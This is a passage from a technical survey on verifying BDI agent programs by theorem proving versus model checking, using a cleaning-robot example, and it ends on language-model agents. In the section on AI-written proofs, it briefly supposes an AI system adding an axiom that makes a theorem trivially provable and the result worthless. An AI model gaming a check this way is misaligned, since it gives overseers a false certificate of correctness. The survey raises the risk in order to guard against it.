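Alechina and colleagues sketch how a program could generate the input instead. Most of the axioms are easy to produce. For A3, a naive generator would write one instance per action for every complete description of the agent's state. The agent has two possible locations, three yes-or-no beliefs about the rooms and battery, and two possible goals, which gives 2⁶ = 64 instances per action and 256 for the four actions. The 64 descriptions outnumber the 36 states counted earlier because they include states that A1 rules out. With ten rooms,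 the same method would need about 21 million instances per action. The researchers acknowledge that this more or less turns theorem proving back into model checking, because the axioms amount to the transition table written out as formulas.

The growth comes from putting the whole state into each axiom. In PDL, [suck]A and [suck]C together imply [suck](A ∧ C), so a generator could treat each fact separately. It would write two axioms for each fact an action leaves unchanged, one stating that the fact stays true if it was true and the other that it stays false if it was false. The two-room agent would then need 48 frame axioms in total, and the number would grow with the number of facts times the number of actions. Alechina and colleagues suggest other remedies, including program slicing and the compact frame axioms of the situation calculus, but they did not build a generator. Even with fewer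 axioms, the search could be long because deciding PDL formulas can take exponential time.

### Resolution for time and knowledge

Resolution is a standard method of automatic proof. The prover assumes the negation of what it wants to prove and combines clauses until it reaches a contradiction. From "p or q" and "not p or r", for example, it infers "q or r". Fisher and his colleagues extended the method to temporal logic, using the same three kinds of clause that METATEM executes. Constraints on the next state combine in the familiar way:

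```
P        → X(q ∨ r)
Q        → X(s ∨ ¬r)
--------------------
(P ∧ Q)  → X(q ∨ s)
```

Eventualities need a rule of their own. Suppose that A makes l false forever from the next state on, while Q requires l to happen eventually. After Q, then, A must not become true before l has happened:

```
A  → X G ¬l
Q  → F l
---------------
Q  → (¬A) W l
```

The operator W, "unless", is like "until" except that its right side need not ever become true. In the car example, a failed start keeps the car from ever moving, and turning on the engine creates an obligation to move. The rule yields the clause

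turn_on → (¬start_fails) W moving.

A resolution prover derives from the clauses alone that start_fails is a dead end, whereas METATEM detects this by choosing start_fails during execution and waiting for a result that never comes.

Establishing the first premise is the difficult part, because specifications seldom contain a clause of the form A → X G ¬l. The prover has to find a set of step clauses, called a loop, that together keep l false forever. For the car, the loop is start_fails → X(start_fails ∧ ¬moving). The original method combined the step clauses in all possible ways before looking for loops, and 20 clauses have over a million combinations. Clare Dixon's search algorithm generated only the combinations it needed. Later provers, TRP and TRP++, used classical resolution for most of the work. Fisher reported in 2002 that TRP++ compared very well with other provers for propositional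 temporal logic.

Agent logics also need operators for attitudes such as belief. *Clausal resolution in a logic of rational agency* (Dixon, Fisher and Bolotov, 2002) gives a resolution system for CTL combined with belief.

KARO (knowledge, abilities, results and opportunities) is a richer agent logic, which van Linder, van der Hoek and Meyer use in *Formalising Abilities and Opportunities of Agents* to reason about what agents know and can do. It distinguishes the ability to do something from the opportunity to do it. A robot that can vacuum keeps that ability when somebody locks the door, but loses the opportunity. KARO combines PDL with operators for knowledge and wishes, among others, so a PDL prover alone cannot handle it.

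Hustadt, Dixon and colleagues (2001), in *Reasoning about Agents in the KARO Framework*, propose two ways to automate proofs in it. One translates the logic into first-order logic by making the possible worlds explicit. "The agent knows clean1 in world w" becomes

∀v (K(w, v) → clean1(v)),

and an ordinary first-order resolution prover can take over. The other embeds KARO in CTL with a knowledge operator and applies temporal resolution. The translation gives access to mature provers, but first-order logic cannot define "after any number of repetitions", which the blind-commitment property requires. CTL can express unbounded time directly.

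Both methods cover only a core of KARO. Five years later, *Verification within the KARO Agent Theory* (Hustadt, Dixon and colleagues, 2006) still dealt with a core and suggested how to extend each method.

### A specification language inside PVS

A proof assistant can work with logics too expressive to automate fully, because a person supplies the proof strategy. *The Cognitive Agents Specification Language and Verification Environment for Multiagent Systems* (Shapiro, Lespérance and Levesque, 2002) takes this approach with CASL. This language combines the situation calculus with ConGolog, a version of Golog in which several programs can run at once. CASLve embeds CASL in the proof assistant PVS.

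Knowledge in CASL has its usual possible-worlds meaning, with Golog's situations as the worlds. A second accessibility relation, for goals, leads to situations in which everything the agent wants has come true, perhaps far in the future. Goals can compare that future with the present, so an agent that wants to get richer has the goal that its total assets *then* exceed its total assets *now*. Messages change these relations. Informing an agent adds to its knowledge, and a request can add to its goals.

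PVS uses higher-order logic, in which one can quantify over functions and predicates. This makes the embedding much simpler. The knowledge operator applies to a formula, so a first-order encoding would need a long list of axioms about formulas and substitution. In PVS, a formula can be a function that takes a situation and returns true or false.

The main theorem Shapiro and colleagues report is that every CASL program without while loops or open-ended repetition terminates. They define a program's length as the largest number of actions and tests it can perform. The plan "if room1 then {suck} else {moveL; suck}" has length 2, and two programs running in parallel have the sum of their lengths. The proof shows that each step of execution leaves a shorter program, so execution must stop. The theorem covers infinitely many programs, with any number of agents, which checking a single state graph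 could not do.

Formalizing the theorem exposed a loophole. CASL has an instruction to choose a value and run a program that depends on it, which PVS represents as a function from values to programs. Such a function could take a number i and return an action repeated i times, producing a program that has no loop and yet no maximum length. Shapiro and colleagues closed the loophole by requiring the function to return programs with the same structure for every value, and they proved that programs keep this property as they run.

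One of the lemmas is that each step shortens the program. To prove it, the user tells PVS to proceed by induction, and PVS creates a separate case for each programming construct. For a test, the user simplifies the formula and expands the definitions of "step" and "length". This leaves 0 < 1, which PVS proves by itself.

Shapiro and colleagues' larger example is a system that schedules meetings. Organizer agents ask personal agents to commit their owners to a meeting, and each personal agent accepts unless the request conflicts with an earlier one. The organizers have no unbounded loops, so the theorem applies to them. The personal agents have to keep listening for requests, but they act only in response to the organizers. The system's clock ticks endlessly, but Shapiro and colleagues expected the whole system to terminate once they had given the clock a time limit. In 2002 they had not yet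 completed the formal proof.

Later researchers have also looked for automatic ways to verify Golog programs. The problem is undecidable in general, but Zarriess and Claßen (2014) identify a large fragment for which an algorithm exists.

### GOAL in Isabelle/HOL

CASL is a specification language, so a proof in CASLve may not apply to the program that controls an agent. Jensen, Hindriks and Villadsen (2021) raise this objection in *On using Theorem Proving for Cognitive Agent-oriented Programming* and start from the programming language GOAL instead. They expected agent programs to suit proof assistants because the programs are short and already use high-level concepts such as beliefs and goals.

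*Machine-checked Verification of Cognitive Agents* (Jensen, 2022) completed the project by formalizing an existing three-layer verification framework for GOAL in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

The bottom layer defines an agent's mental state as a list of beliefs and a list of goals, all of them propositional formulas. The beliefs must be consistent, and every goal must be achievable in principle and not already believed. The agent believes p if p follows from its stored beliefs. It has p as a goal if p follows from one of its stored goals and it does not yet believe p. An agent with the stored goal clean1 ∧ clean2 therefore also has the goal clean1 until it believes that room 1 is clean. The programmer must list negative beliefs explicitly because this agent, unlike the SimpleAPL agent, does not treat a missing belief as false.

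The middle layer describes actions by Hoare triples, a notation from conventional program verification. The triple

{B room1 ∧ B battery} suck {B clean1}

means that if the first condition is true before the action, the last is true afterwards. When the agent cannot perform the action, nothing changes, and the last condition must already be true. The user supplies triples for what each action changes and what it leaves alone. The user then has to prove that some way of updating beliefs satisfies all of them, since contradictory triples would make every property provable.

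The top layer is a temporal logic over infinite runs, which Jensen calls traces. It considers only fair traces, in which the agent tries every action again and again. To prove that A leads directly to C, the user shows two things:

- Every action, performed while A is true and C is false, either keeps A true or makes C true.
- At least one action makes C true.

Since the agent will eventually try the helpful action, and A stays true until then, C must become true. Longer proofs chain such steps together. *Towards Verifying a Blocks World for Teams GOAL Agent* (Jensen, 2021) likens the method to UNITY, a framework for parallel programs that other researchers had already formalized in Isabelle.

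This kind of fairness is a weak assumption. The GOAL cleaning agent, which can move back and forth without cleaning, might move to room 2, try the suction rule for room 1, move back, and then try the suction rule for room 2, failing both times because it is in the wrong room. If it repeats this cycle forever, it tries every rule infinitely often, so the trace is fair, but both rooms stay dirty. A user trying to prove that the agent cleans room 1 could not prove the first condition, because the rule for moving right makes "the agent is in room 1" false without cleaning anything.

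Jensen's example is an agent that fetches a block. It starts in a drop zone, goes to a room, moves next to a block, picks it up, returns, and puts it down. The proof shows that the agent comes to believe it has collected the block, and has five steps, one for each action. By the two conditions above, each step needs a triple for each of the five actions and another for the helpful one. The proof therefore needs 30 triples, even though only one action is possible at each point.

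The framework is about 2,400 lines long and loads in a few seconds. The example adds another 1,100 lines and loads in about a minute, though Jensen had not optimized it. The framework only has to be written once, but every new agent needs its own version of the example's 1,100 lines. The example is also easier than a real program, because Jensen significantly simplified the code it came from.

The framework handles only one agent. Because its logic is propositional, a programmer cannot write one rule for all blocks. Hindriks had proposed a first-order verification logic for GOAL, but Jensen's formalization follows an earlier, propositional framework. The framework also assumes that only the agent's own actions change its mental state, so a sensor cannot report an unexpected event between actions, such as the thruster failure in the satellite example.

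Yang and Holvoet (2022), in *Generating Safe Autonomous Decision-Making in ROS*, considered GOAL ideal for deductive verification because its agents choose actions by logical derivation. But they listed the same restrictions to one agent and propositional logic, and added that users must know Isabelle because the process is not automatic. They instead translated GOAL programs into input for the model checkers Prism and Storm.

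### When a proof attempt fails

Jensen describes the manual proofs as tedious and Isabelle's automation as poorly suited to them without further work. Jensen and colleagues write that proof assistants are still accessible mostly to specialists, who use them where the effort is worthwhile. Neither Jensen nor Shapiro and colleagues report how many hours their proofs took, so line counts are the best available measure of effort. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) reports that AI agents can now do some of this work for ordinary programs.

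Much of the expertise is needed to understand why proofs fail. For example, between plans, if the cleaning agent is in room 2 with a charged battery, it believes that at least one room is clean. A proof by induction must show that each round preserves this property. The attempt fails on a state in which the agent is in room 1 with a flat battery and both rooms are dirty. The property is true in that state, but after the agent moves right and charges, it is in room 2 with a charged battery and both rooms are still dirty.

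The agent never reaches such a state from its usual start, so this is not a fault in the agent. The user has to notice this and prove something stronger, for example by adding that at least one room is clean whenever the battery is flat. If both statements hold before a round, both hold after it. A model checker would not have needed the added statement, because it checks only reachable states.

Proof tools sometimes help with diagnosis. As Jensen and colleagues point out, Isabelle automatically searches for counterexamples and warns the user when a goal is false. But the counterexample refutes only the current goal, which may be a step in the induction and not the property itself. It may also reveal only a missing axiom. If the user forgets to state that moving leaves clean1 unchanged, the axioms allow an agent that forgets about room 1 as soon as it leaves. A counterexample from a program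 model checker like AJPF is a run of the program, so the programmer can replay it.

### Does the logic describe the program?

A successful proof applies to the program only if the axioms describe it correctly. Alechina and colleagues proved their translation correct on paper, but they wrote the provers' input by hand, and it does not fully match the translation. In SimpleAPL, the agent can charge in any room when its battery is flat, but the axioms given to the provers allow it to charge only in room 2. This does not affect the properties they proved, because the program always goes to room 2 before charging. However, one could also use these axioms to prove that the agent can't clean room 1 and then charge there, although SimpleAPL allows it.

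Another axiom in the input for blind commitment appears to contain a mistake. It states that an agent that believes room 1 is clean and then cleans room 2 ends up with the goal of cleaning room 1. The proof still succeeds because the property allows either the belief or the goal. Neither prover could have detected these mistakes, since a prover has no access to the original program.

Isabelle checks every step of Jensen's proof, but it does not check the translation from program text to logic. Jensen had outlined a mechanical transformation in earlier work but did not formalize it in Isabelle. If someone transcribes a GOAL rule incorrectly, the proof will apply to a different agent from the one the program defines.

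Mendez and Kampik (2025), in *Can Proof Assistants Verify Multi-Agent Systems?*, try to narrow this gap with a programming language called Soda. A compiler translates Soda source into Scala, which runs, and partly into Lean, a proof assistant in which the programmer writes the proofs. Their example is a marketplace in which a mediator transfers items and money between agents, and they prove that changing an item in a list does not change the list's length. They chose this simple property partly because even it takes some effort to prove.

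The fast way to compute a list's length is hard to reason about, so Mendez and Kampik also wrote a simple version for the proofs and proved that the two always give the same answer. The verified code manages items and accounts, and has no explicit beliefs or goals. The Lean proofs do not cover the Java libraries that a Soda program may use, including the one that handles communication between agents in the marketplace.

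## When should a verification logic be designed for theorem proving?

The two-room cleaning agent gives little reason to prefer proof to model checking, because its model is small and the proof covers the same configurations that a model checker would. Alechina and colleagues chose proof because they knew of no model-checking framework for PDL, but the logic didn't require it, since a program can evaluate a PDL formula in a finite model in much the same way as a CTL formula. Other researchers had already checked agents in similar languages by encoding them in Maude, a rewriting language that comes with an LTL model checker.

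The case for theorem proving is stronger when one finite model can't cover the claim. This happens with the cleaning agent when the designer doesn't fix the number of rooms.

### Any number of rooms

Suppose a manufacturer sells the robot for buildings of every size and wants to know that it always finishes. The original actions moveL and moveR cover only two rooms, so let go(r) take the agent to room r from any other room. Let s be the room with the socket. The program then has one cleaning rule for each room r, and one charging rule:

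```
clean(r) <- battery  | if in(r) then {suck} else {go(r); suck}
         <- -battery | if in(s) then {charge} else {go(s); charge}
```

The agent starts in one of the n rooms with a charged battery and the goal of cleaning every room. Let g be the number of goals it has left, and let b be 1 if the battery is charged and 0 if it is flat. The proof follows a single number,

m = 2g − b.

As long as any goal is left, each round of the program lowers m by exactly one:

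| Battery before the round | What the agent does | m before | m after |
|---|---|---|---|
| charged | cleans one room, which removes one goal and drains the battery | 2g − 1 | 2(g − 1) = 2g − 2 |
| flat | charges, which leaves the goals as they were | 2g | 2g − 1 |

At the start m is 2n − 1, so after 2n − 1 rounds it is 0. Then 2g = b, and since b is either 0 or 1, both g and b must be 0, so no goals are left. The agent drops a goal only when it believes the room is clean, and no action removes that belief, so it now believes all n rooms are clean. This takes three rounds with two rooms, as in the formula about vac³, and 99 with 50 rooms.

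The proof also has to show that no round gets stuck. If the battery is charged and a goal is left, the rule for that goal's room applies. The agent is always in exactly one room, so it can either suck at once or drive to the right room first, and driving does not use up the charge. If the battery is flat, the charging rule applies and its plan can always run. That rule has no goal attached, so the agent charges once more after cleaning the last room. This takes m to −1, and the agent stops after 2n rounds.

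The argument has the same two cases whether the building has two rooms or two thousand, whereas a model checker needs a new model for each size.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The agent finishes one plan before it adopts another. Under the interleaved strategy it can adopt two cleaning plans on a single charge and get stuck.
- It drops each goal as soon as it believes it has achieved it, and it acquires no new ones.
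- It can drive directly from any room to any other.
- Its beliefs are correct and its actions succeed. Without this, the proof shows only that the agent believes the rooms are clean.

The proof also makes it easy to see what happens when an assumption fails. Suppose a dog dirties a clean room between two rounds, and a sensor removes the agent's belief and restores its goal. This raises m by 2. If it happens k times in all, every room is clean after 2(n + k) − 1 rounds. If the dog never stops, m can keep rising, and the agent is not guaranteed to finish.

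### Claims about every agent of a kind

A designer may also want a result that covers many programs. Blind commitment is a simple example. Alechina and colleagues proved it for the cleaning agent, but SimpleAPL's rule for updating beliefs and goals supports a much more general claim.

Suppose p is a simple fact, such as clean1, and no action in a SimpleAPL program removes the belief p. If the agent has p as a goal, then from that moment on it either has the goal p or believes p. We can prove this one action at a time. An agent that believes p before an action still believes it afterwards, because no action removes that belief. An agent that has the goal p either comes to believe p or keeps the goal, because it drops only goals that it believes it has achieved.

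This proof covers programs with any number of rules, any plans and either execution strategy. To apply it to a new agent, the designer only has to read through the list of action effects. A model checker would have to be rerun for each program, and no number of runs would establish the general claim. Shapiro and colleagues' termination theorem for CASL programs with bounded loops is a result of the same kind.

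The condition about removing beliefs is necessary. Suppose an agent can also open a window, and this action removes the belief clean1 because leaves blow in. The agent could clean the room, drop the goal and then open the window, which would leave it with neither the goal nor the belief.

### Quantified and nested attitudes

Hindriks (2010), in *A Verification Logic for GOAL Agents*, presents a logic in which beliefs and goals can contain variables and quantifiers. The order of the operators then makes a difference. Compare

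∀r Goal clean(r)

with

Goal ∀r clean(r).

An agent that satisfies ∀r Goal clean(r) has a separate goal for each room and may achieve these goals at different times, whereas one that satisfies Goal ∀r clean(r) has the single goal that all the rooms be clean at once. In Hindriks's logic, the single goal implies the separate ones, but not vice versa. If the dog dirties room 1 while the agent is cleaning room 2, an agent that has separate goals and does not restore achieved ones can leave room 1 dirty, but an agent with the single goal has to go back and clean it.

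Some formulas with quantifiers can be checked without a proof. If a building has four rooms, a tool can replace "for every room" with a conjunction of four formulas and check the result in a finite model. This becomes difficult when nobody can list the objects in advance, as with customers, messages or rooms in buildings not yet built.

Beliefs about beliefs are similar. Hindriks does not allow one belief operator inside another, but this loses no expressive power for a single agent that is aware of its own beliefs, since every nested formula has an equivalent without nesting. With several agents, nesting adds expressive power, but model checkers such as MCMAS can evaluate nested knowledge to any fixed depth. A proof becomes necessary when the depth has no limit. An example is the claim that, when a line of robots passes on a message, the first believes that the second believes, and so on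 to the end, however long the line is. Proving this requires induction on the line's length.

### Results that someone will use again

Jensen's work on GOAL uses a simple invariant as a reusable lemma: the block-fetching agent is never in two places at once. Jensen treats this as a separate result because several steps of the correctness proof need it. The n-room proof uses the same fact about the cleaning agent in both of its cases. Uribe's *Combinations of Model Checking and Theorem Proving* describes how people usually build larger proofs this way, proving invariants of increasing strength and using each one as a lemma for those that follow.

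Lemmas can save work when a program changes. Suppose the programmer lets the cleaning robot charge wherever it is and shortens the charging plan to {charge}. The proof's case for a charged battery stays the same, and its case for a flat battery becomes slightly simpler. A program model checker has to explore the new program from the start.

How much work the designer saves depends on which lemma the change breaks. If the robot gets a battery that lasts for two rooms, m no longer falls by one in each round. The agent needs n rounds of cleaning and one recharge after every second room except the last, and the designer has to find a different measure. With a model checker, the user would only have to run it again for each size of building.

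A finished proof can also serve as a certificate. Suppose a hospital wants evidence that its cleaning robots always recharge in time. The manufacturer can hand over a proof file, and the hospital's engineers can check every step with a proof assistant. The assistant does not have to search for the proof again, and it does not matter who wrote the proof or how. A model checker that finds a violation similarly produces a counterexample that anyone can replay, but if it finds none, there is usually nothing comparable to hand over, and a sceptical buyer has to repeat the check. The manufacturer could export a list of all reachable states as evidence, but the list would be as large as the model.

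The certificate covers only what follows from the axioms. If they describe the battery incorrectly, the proof file will still pass.

### When model checking is the better choice

Most verification tasks do not meet these conditions. The designer has one program with a modest number of states and wants to know whether it works. The program probably still contains errors, and the property may be wrong too. Model checking is useful here because it runs automatically and returns a counterexample when the property fails, two advantages that Uribe emphasizes.

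A failed proof gives the user much less information than a counterexample. The system may be faulty, the property may be false, or the proof may only need a better lemma. In the garbage robot example, the counterexample showed that the property was wrong, not the robots. Someone trying to prove that property would have got stuck and had to discover this without a counterexample.

Jensen's work also gives little reason to prefer theorem proving for a single small agent. Jensen describes the propositional version of the GOAL proof framework as similar in many ways to model checking, because the user works through the possible states of the program. Richer logics might have advantages over finite-state models, but in 2021 Jensen called this speculative.

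Even a designer who wants a general theorem should usually start with a model checker. Uribe recommends checking small instances of a system before attempting the full proof. For the cleaning agent, that means checking the program with two or three rooms. Suppose the programmer attached the charging rule to the goal of cleaning the socket room. If the agent cleaned that room first, it would then have a flat battery and no rule that applied. Checking the program with two rooms would find this run before anyone spent time on a proof that cannot succeed.

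### What a logic for proof needs

The n-room proof depends on how the logic represents beliefs. When the battery is charged, a round of cleaning must remove exactly one goal, and it does because the agent's beliefs are a stored set to which suction adds only one fact. Suppose the agent also had the goal floor_tidy, and its beliefs were closed under the rule that the floor is tidy when all the rooms are clean. The last suction would then remove two goals, and the measure would no longer fall by one.

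The belief operator has to match what the program does with its data. Alechina and colleagues distinguish two cases. If the agent runs a logical reasoner, the logic should treat the agent's beliefs as closed under the reasoner's inferences. If the agent only looks up stored facts, the logic should not assume any inference.

The action axioms also have to be local, which means that each one describes an effect without describing the whole state. The naive method for generating the axiom A3 fails this test. Its number of instances depends on n, so no finite list covers every building. Hindriks avoids this with successor state axioms, a device that Raymond Reiter developed for the situation calculus. There is one for each predicate, and it states everything that can change it. With suck(r) for suction in room r, two of the cleaning agent's axioms would be

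∀r G(X B clean(r) ↔ (X Done suck(r) ∨ B clean(r)))

G(X B battery ↔ (X Done charge ∨ (B battery ∧ ¬∃r X Done suck(r)))).

Done marks the action that led to a state. In the next state, the agent believes that a room is clean exactly when it has just used suction there or already believed the room was clean. It believes that the battery is charged exactly when it has just charged it, or when it already believed the battery was charged and has not just used suction. These formulas stay the same when the building grows.

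The axioms must also allow exactly the runs that the program can have. If they leave out a possible run, a proof may not cover everything the agent can do, and if they allow impossible runs, some true properties will be unprovable. Hindriks translates a GOAL program into a set of axioms and proves that the sequences satisfying them correspond exactly to the program's runs.

The agent's goals made this difficult. Suppose the axioms state that the agent has the goals clean1 and clean2. They do not yet rule out a third goal, so a prover cannot derive that the agent lacks one, although GOAL programs often test for exactly that. For beliefs, Hindriks solves the same problem with axioms such as

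∀x (B in(x) ↔ x = room1),

which means that the agent believes it is in room 1 and nowhere else. For goals, he introduces an operator for "the agent's only goal is p". This works only for agents that have at most one goal at a time.

The cleaning agent's n goals would therefore have to become a single goal, clean(1) ∧ … ∧ clean(n). A GOAL agent keeps such a goal until it believes the whole conjunction, so g would have to count the rooms in the goal that the agent does not yet believe are clean, rather than the goals on the agent's list. Hindriks has an operator for this, the achievement goal, which holds for p when p is part of a goal and the agent does not believe p.

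A designer also wants a proof system that is sound and, if possible, complete, so that no proof attempt fails for lack of an axiom. The PDL system of Alechina and colleagues is both. Hindriks did not prove completeness, so his axioms may have semantic consequences that nobody can derive from them.

No proof system can derive all the valid formulas of full first-order temporal logic, so a designer who needs to reason about an unlimited number of objects has to restrict the formulas or accept that some valid ones will have no proof. In the n-room case, I would give up completeness first, because a logic without quantifiers cannot express the theorem. In PDL, vac³ and vac⁵ are different programs, and no single formula covers vac²ⁿ⁻¹ for every n. The theorem also needs arithmetic and induction, which is a reason to embed the agent logic in a proof assistant that already has them.

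### Infinite systems that can be model checked

Model checking is sometimes possible even when a system has infinitely many states. *Verification of Agent-Based Artifact Systems* (Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Patrizi, 2013) studies agents that work on business records such as orders and invoices. Its property language combines time, knowledge and quantifiers over data. No algorithm can check such properties in general, because the records may contain values from an infinite set.

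Belardinelli and colleagues show that the problem becomes decidable if there is a limit on how many different values the system contains at any one moment and the system is uniform, which roughly means that it behaves the same way when its data values are consistently replaced with others. For example, an order desk that has at most 50 open orders but never reuses an order number goes through infinitely many states over time. But if the program only tests whether two numbers are equal, a checker can replace them with a finite supply of stand-ins and reuse each one after its order is closed.

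This result considerably weakens the case for proof, because it covers unlimited data and quantified statements about what agents know, which seemed to call for a theorem prover. But the problem is still EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the input. The method also does not extend to the n-room theorem, because an agent for n rooms stores facts about all n rooms at once, and the number of values it stores has no limit if n is unlimited.

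Other methods look for a formula that describes an infinite set of states. In *Infinite States Verification in Game-Theoretic Logics*, Kmiec and Lespérance apply one such method to games in the situation calculus. The method starts with a formula for the states in which a player has already won, then extends it to include the states from which the player can win in one move, then in two, and so on. If two successive formulas are equivalent, the method has found every state from which the player can win, even if there are infinitely many.

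Two of their games have an infinite row of lights, one for each integer. In Light World, players X and O take turns to flip any switch, and X wins when lights 1 and 2 are on. In Oil Lamp World, X plays alone and wants lamp 1 to be on, but can light a lamp only if the next lamp along is already lit. The method gives these answers when it asks whether X can possibly win, assuming that O helps in Light World:

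| Moves allowed | Light World: X can win if | Oil Lamp World: X can win if |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | lights 1 and 2 are on | lamp 1 is on |
| at most 1 | light 1 or light 2 is on | a lamp from 1 to 2 is on |
| at most 2 | always | a lamp from 1 to 3 is on |
| at most 3 | always | a lamp from 1 to 4 is on |

In Light World, the last two formulas are equivalent, so the method stops with a complete answer. In Oil Lamp World, each formula covers one more lamp than the one before, and the method never stops. Kmiec and Lespérance get it to stop by adding two facts: lamp 5 is on at the start, and a lamp that is on at the start stays on forever. They prove the second by induction.

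The n-room theorem raises the same difficulty as the oil lamps. After i steps, the method would have found the states in which m is at most i. The formulas would keep changing because there is always a building with more rooms, so the user would again need induction to finish the argument.

Kmiec and Lespérance worked out these examples by hand. They also tried a version of tic-tac-toe on an infinite row of cells, where the method stopped only after 11 steps and a long proof with many cases. Much of that work was needed because they left out simple facts, such as that the marker for the next free cell on the left is always to the left of the one on the right. Including such facts makes the proof much simpler.

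The Prolog tool avoids difficult logical reasoning by not testing whether successive formulas are equivalent. It can often confirm that a player can eventually win, but in an infinite game it can never establish that the player cannot. In Light World it does not even confirm the two-move win from the start, because it would first have to rule out a win in one move by examining infinitely many first moves. It succeeds if the user limits the players to the first ten switches, which makes the game finite.

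A different approach gives the whole problem to a first-order prover. In *Verifying Strategic Abilities in Multi-Agent Systems via First-Order Entailment*, Belardinelli and Malvone do this for part of ATL, the logic of what groups of agents can achieve. To check whether a group can reach a goal, they introduce a predicate P for the states from which it can. One axiom puts every goal state in P. Another puts a state in P if the group has a move from there that leads into P whatever the others do. Many sets satisfy these axioms, including the set of all states. But a state that belongs to every such set belongs to the smallest one, which contains only states from which the group can reach its goal. The prover therefore checks whether the axioms entail that the initial state is in P.

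This method works for infinite systems and needs no separate search through the states. However, as is common with first-order logic, the prover may run forever if the claim is false. The method also mainly covers claims that something can eventually happen. Belardinelli and Malvone prove that adding any other ATL operator would require reasoning beyond first-order logic.

They present no new experiments, but they describe earlier ones that used a related method for CTL with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether formulas about numbers and other data types can be satisfied. In some cases, the solver verified a leader-election protocol faster for an unlimited number of processes than for a fixed number. The general claim can be easier to prove than a claim about a large fixed number of processes because the solver does not have to keep track of each one.

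Here the difference between the two approaches is partly one of naming. Belardinelli and Malvone call their problem model checking, but a theorem prover solves it.

### Proofs that build a finite model

Verification can also combine proof with model checking. *Combining Theorem Proving and Model Checking through Symbolic Analysis* (Shankar, 2000) proposes using proof for small local steps and model checking for properties of the whole system. Earlier researchers had tried calling a model checker from inside a theorem prover, but Shankar considers those attempts not very successful, because proofs about infinite systems seldom break down into finite problems.

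The example is a simplified version of Leslie Lamport's bakery algorithm, in which two processes take turns using a shared resource. A process that wants the resource takes a ticket numbered one higher than the other's. It may proceed if the other process has no ticket or a higher number, and it gives up its ticket when it finishes. The ticket numbers x and y can grow without limit, so the system has infinitely many states.

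Shankar replaces the numbers with three yes-or-no facts: x = 0, y = 0 and x < y. A theorem prover works out how each step affects them. For example, after the first process sets x to y + 1, x < y must be false. Automatic procedures can handle proofs this simple. Each process is sleeping, trying or using the resource, so the new system has at most 3 · 3 · 2³ = 72 states. A model checker then confirms that the two processes never use the resource at the same time, and the result also holds for the original algorithm.

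The user has to guess which facts matter, but the model checker computes how to combine them into an invariant by exploring the small system. This saves the user work, since even three facts allow 256 candidate invariants.

A simplified model of the n-room agent might record only whether any goal is left and whether the battery is charged. This gives four states for a building of any size. But in this model, cleaning a room may or may not remove the last goal, so the agent can clean and recharge forever with some goal always left. A model checker would report this loop as a counterexample, although the real agent has no such run. As Uribe explains, a property that fails in a simplified model may still hold in the original system.

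The designer can remove the false counterexample by proving that m falls in every round and adding this lemma to the small model. Since m never goes below −1, the loop cannot repeat forever. For this agent, the lemma is nearly the whole proof. In a larger program with rules for doors, lifts and messages, the model checker could check how those rules interact, while the lemma covered the number of rooms.

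### Proofs written by AI

For a long time, the main argument against theorem proving was the amount of work it took, much of it routine, as in Jensen's block-fetching example. AI systems are well suited to this work because a proof assistant rejects every incorrect step. Users therefore do not have to trust the system that wrote the proof, and a failed attempt wastes only computing time.

AI agents already write long machine-checked proofs in mathematics, and the 2026 paper *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* reports progress on ordinary programs. It is less clear how much work this would save in verifying agent programs. Mathematicians can build on large libraries of checked results, but agent languages such as GOAL have very little like this. Someone may have to build such libraries for agent languages first, though AI could help with that too.

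Theorem proving would be most useful for designs like those in *Natural Synthesis*, which work for any number of clients but which a model checker could confirm only for particular numbers. An AI system that can write the general design might also write an inductive proof that it is correct. The proof would cover any number of clients, and the user could check it without understanding how the system found it.

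Making proofs easier to produce also weakens the objection that a change to the program can make a proof useless. If the cleaning robot gets a larger battery, an AI system can look for a new measure and try the proof again. This makes proof more attractive for programs that change often, provided the axioms are easy to regenerate.

The axioms now need more care. A proof assistant checks that the conclusion follows from the axioms, but not that the axioms describe the robot. The hand-written input for the SimpleAPL proofs contained a mistake that no prover could detect. If an AI system writes the axioms as well as the proof, it may add an axiom that makes the theorem easy to prove but the result worthless. It is safer to generate the axioms from the program with a fixed translator, have a person read the theorem, and leave only the proof to the AI.

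AI helps less when a property is false. If a system has searched for a day without finding a proof, the designer still does not know whether the robot is faulty or the search was too short. Running the model checker on two or three rooms is still the quickest way to find out that something is wrong.

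## Do these methods apply to agents built on language models?

A language-model agent chooses its actions with a neural network trained on text. Ordinary software sends the network a prompt containing the task, the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The network returns text, from which the software extracts a tool call such as "cancel reservation 123". The software runs the tool, adds the result to the record and prompts the network again.

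This loop resembles the reasoning cycle of a BDI agent, and the software around the network is an ordinary program. But the choice of action comes from billions of numerical weights. The agent has no belief base to read, no plan library to enumerate, and no rules that define which action follows from which beliefs.

### What would "the agent believes p" mean?

The grounding problem of the early BDI logics therefore arises again. If a designer replaces the cleaning agent's planning rules with a language model and gives it a file for notes, the designer could define B clean1 as "the file lists room 1 as clean". But the agent may vacuum room 1 again even when the file lists it as clean, so this "belief" would have no fixed connection to what the agent does.

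Another option is to look for beliefs inside the network. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, note that researchers have no unified theory of what to look for. They propose that an internal representation counts as belief-like if it is accurate, coherent and uniform across subjects, and if the network uses it to produce its output. *Are language models rational?* (2024) grants that a network's internal states represent the world, but argues that representing something is not enough for believing it.

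*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin, 2026) infers a degree of belief from some of a language model's answers, then tests whether that number predicts the model's responses to new prompts. For highly capable models, the predictions are accurate enough that ascribing beliefs to the models is a useful way to predict their behaviour. Model checking, however, requires "the agent believes p" to be either true or false in each state, and a number fitted to past answers does not settle which it is.

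The verification experiments described below avoid the problem by leaving attitudes out. Their properties concern actions, tool results and data.

### Checking the network's own choices

If the task is small enough, a checker can query the language model for its action in every state. The tool in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) does this. It describes the starting state in English, prompts the language model for an action, records every state that the action could lead to, and repeats this for each new state. The model checker Storm then calculates the exact probability of failure.

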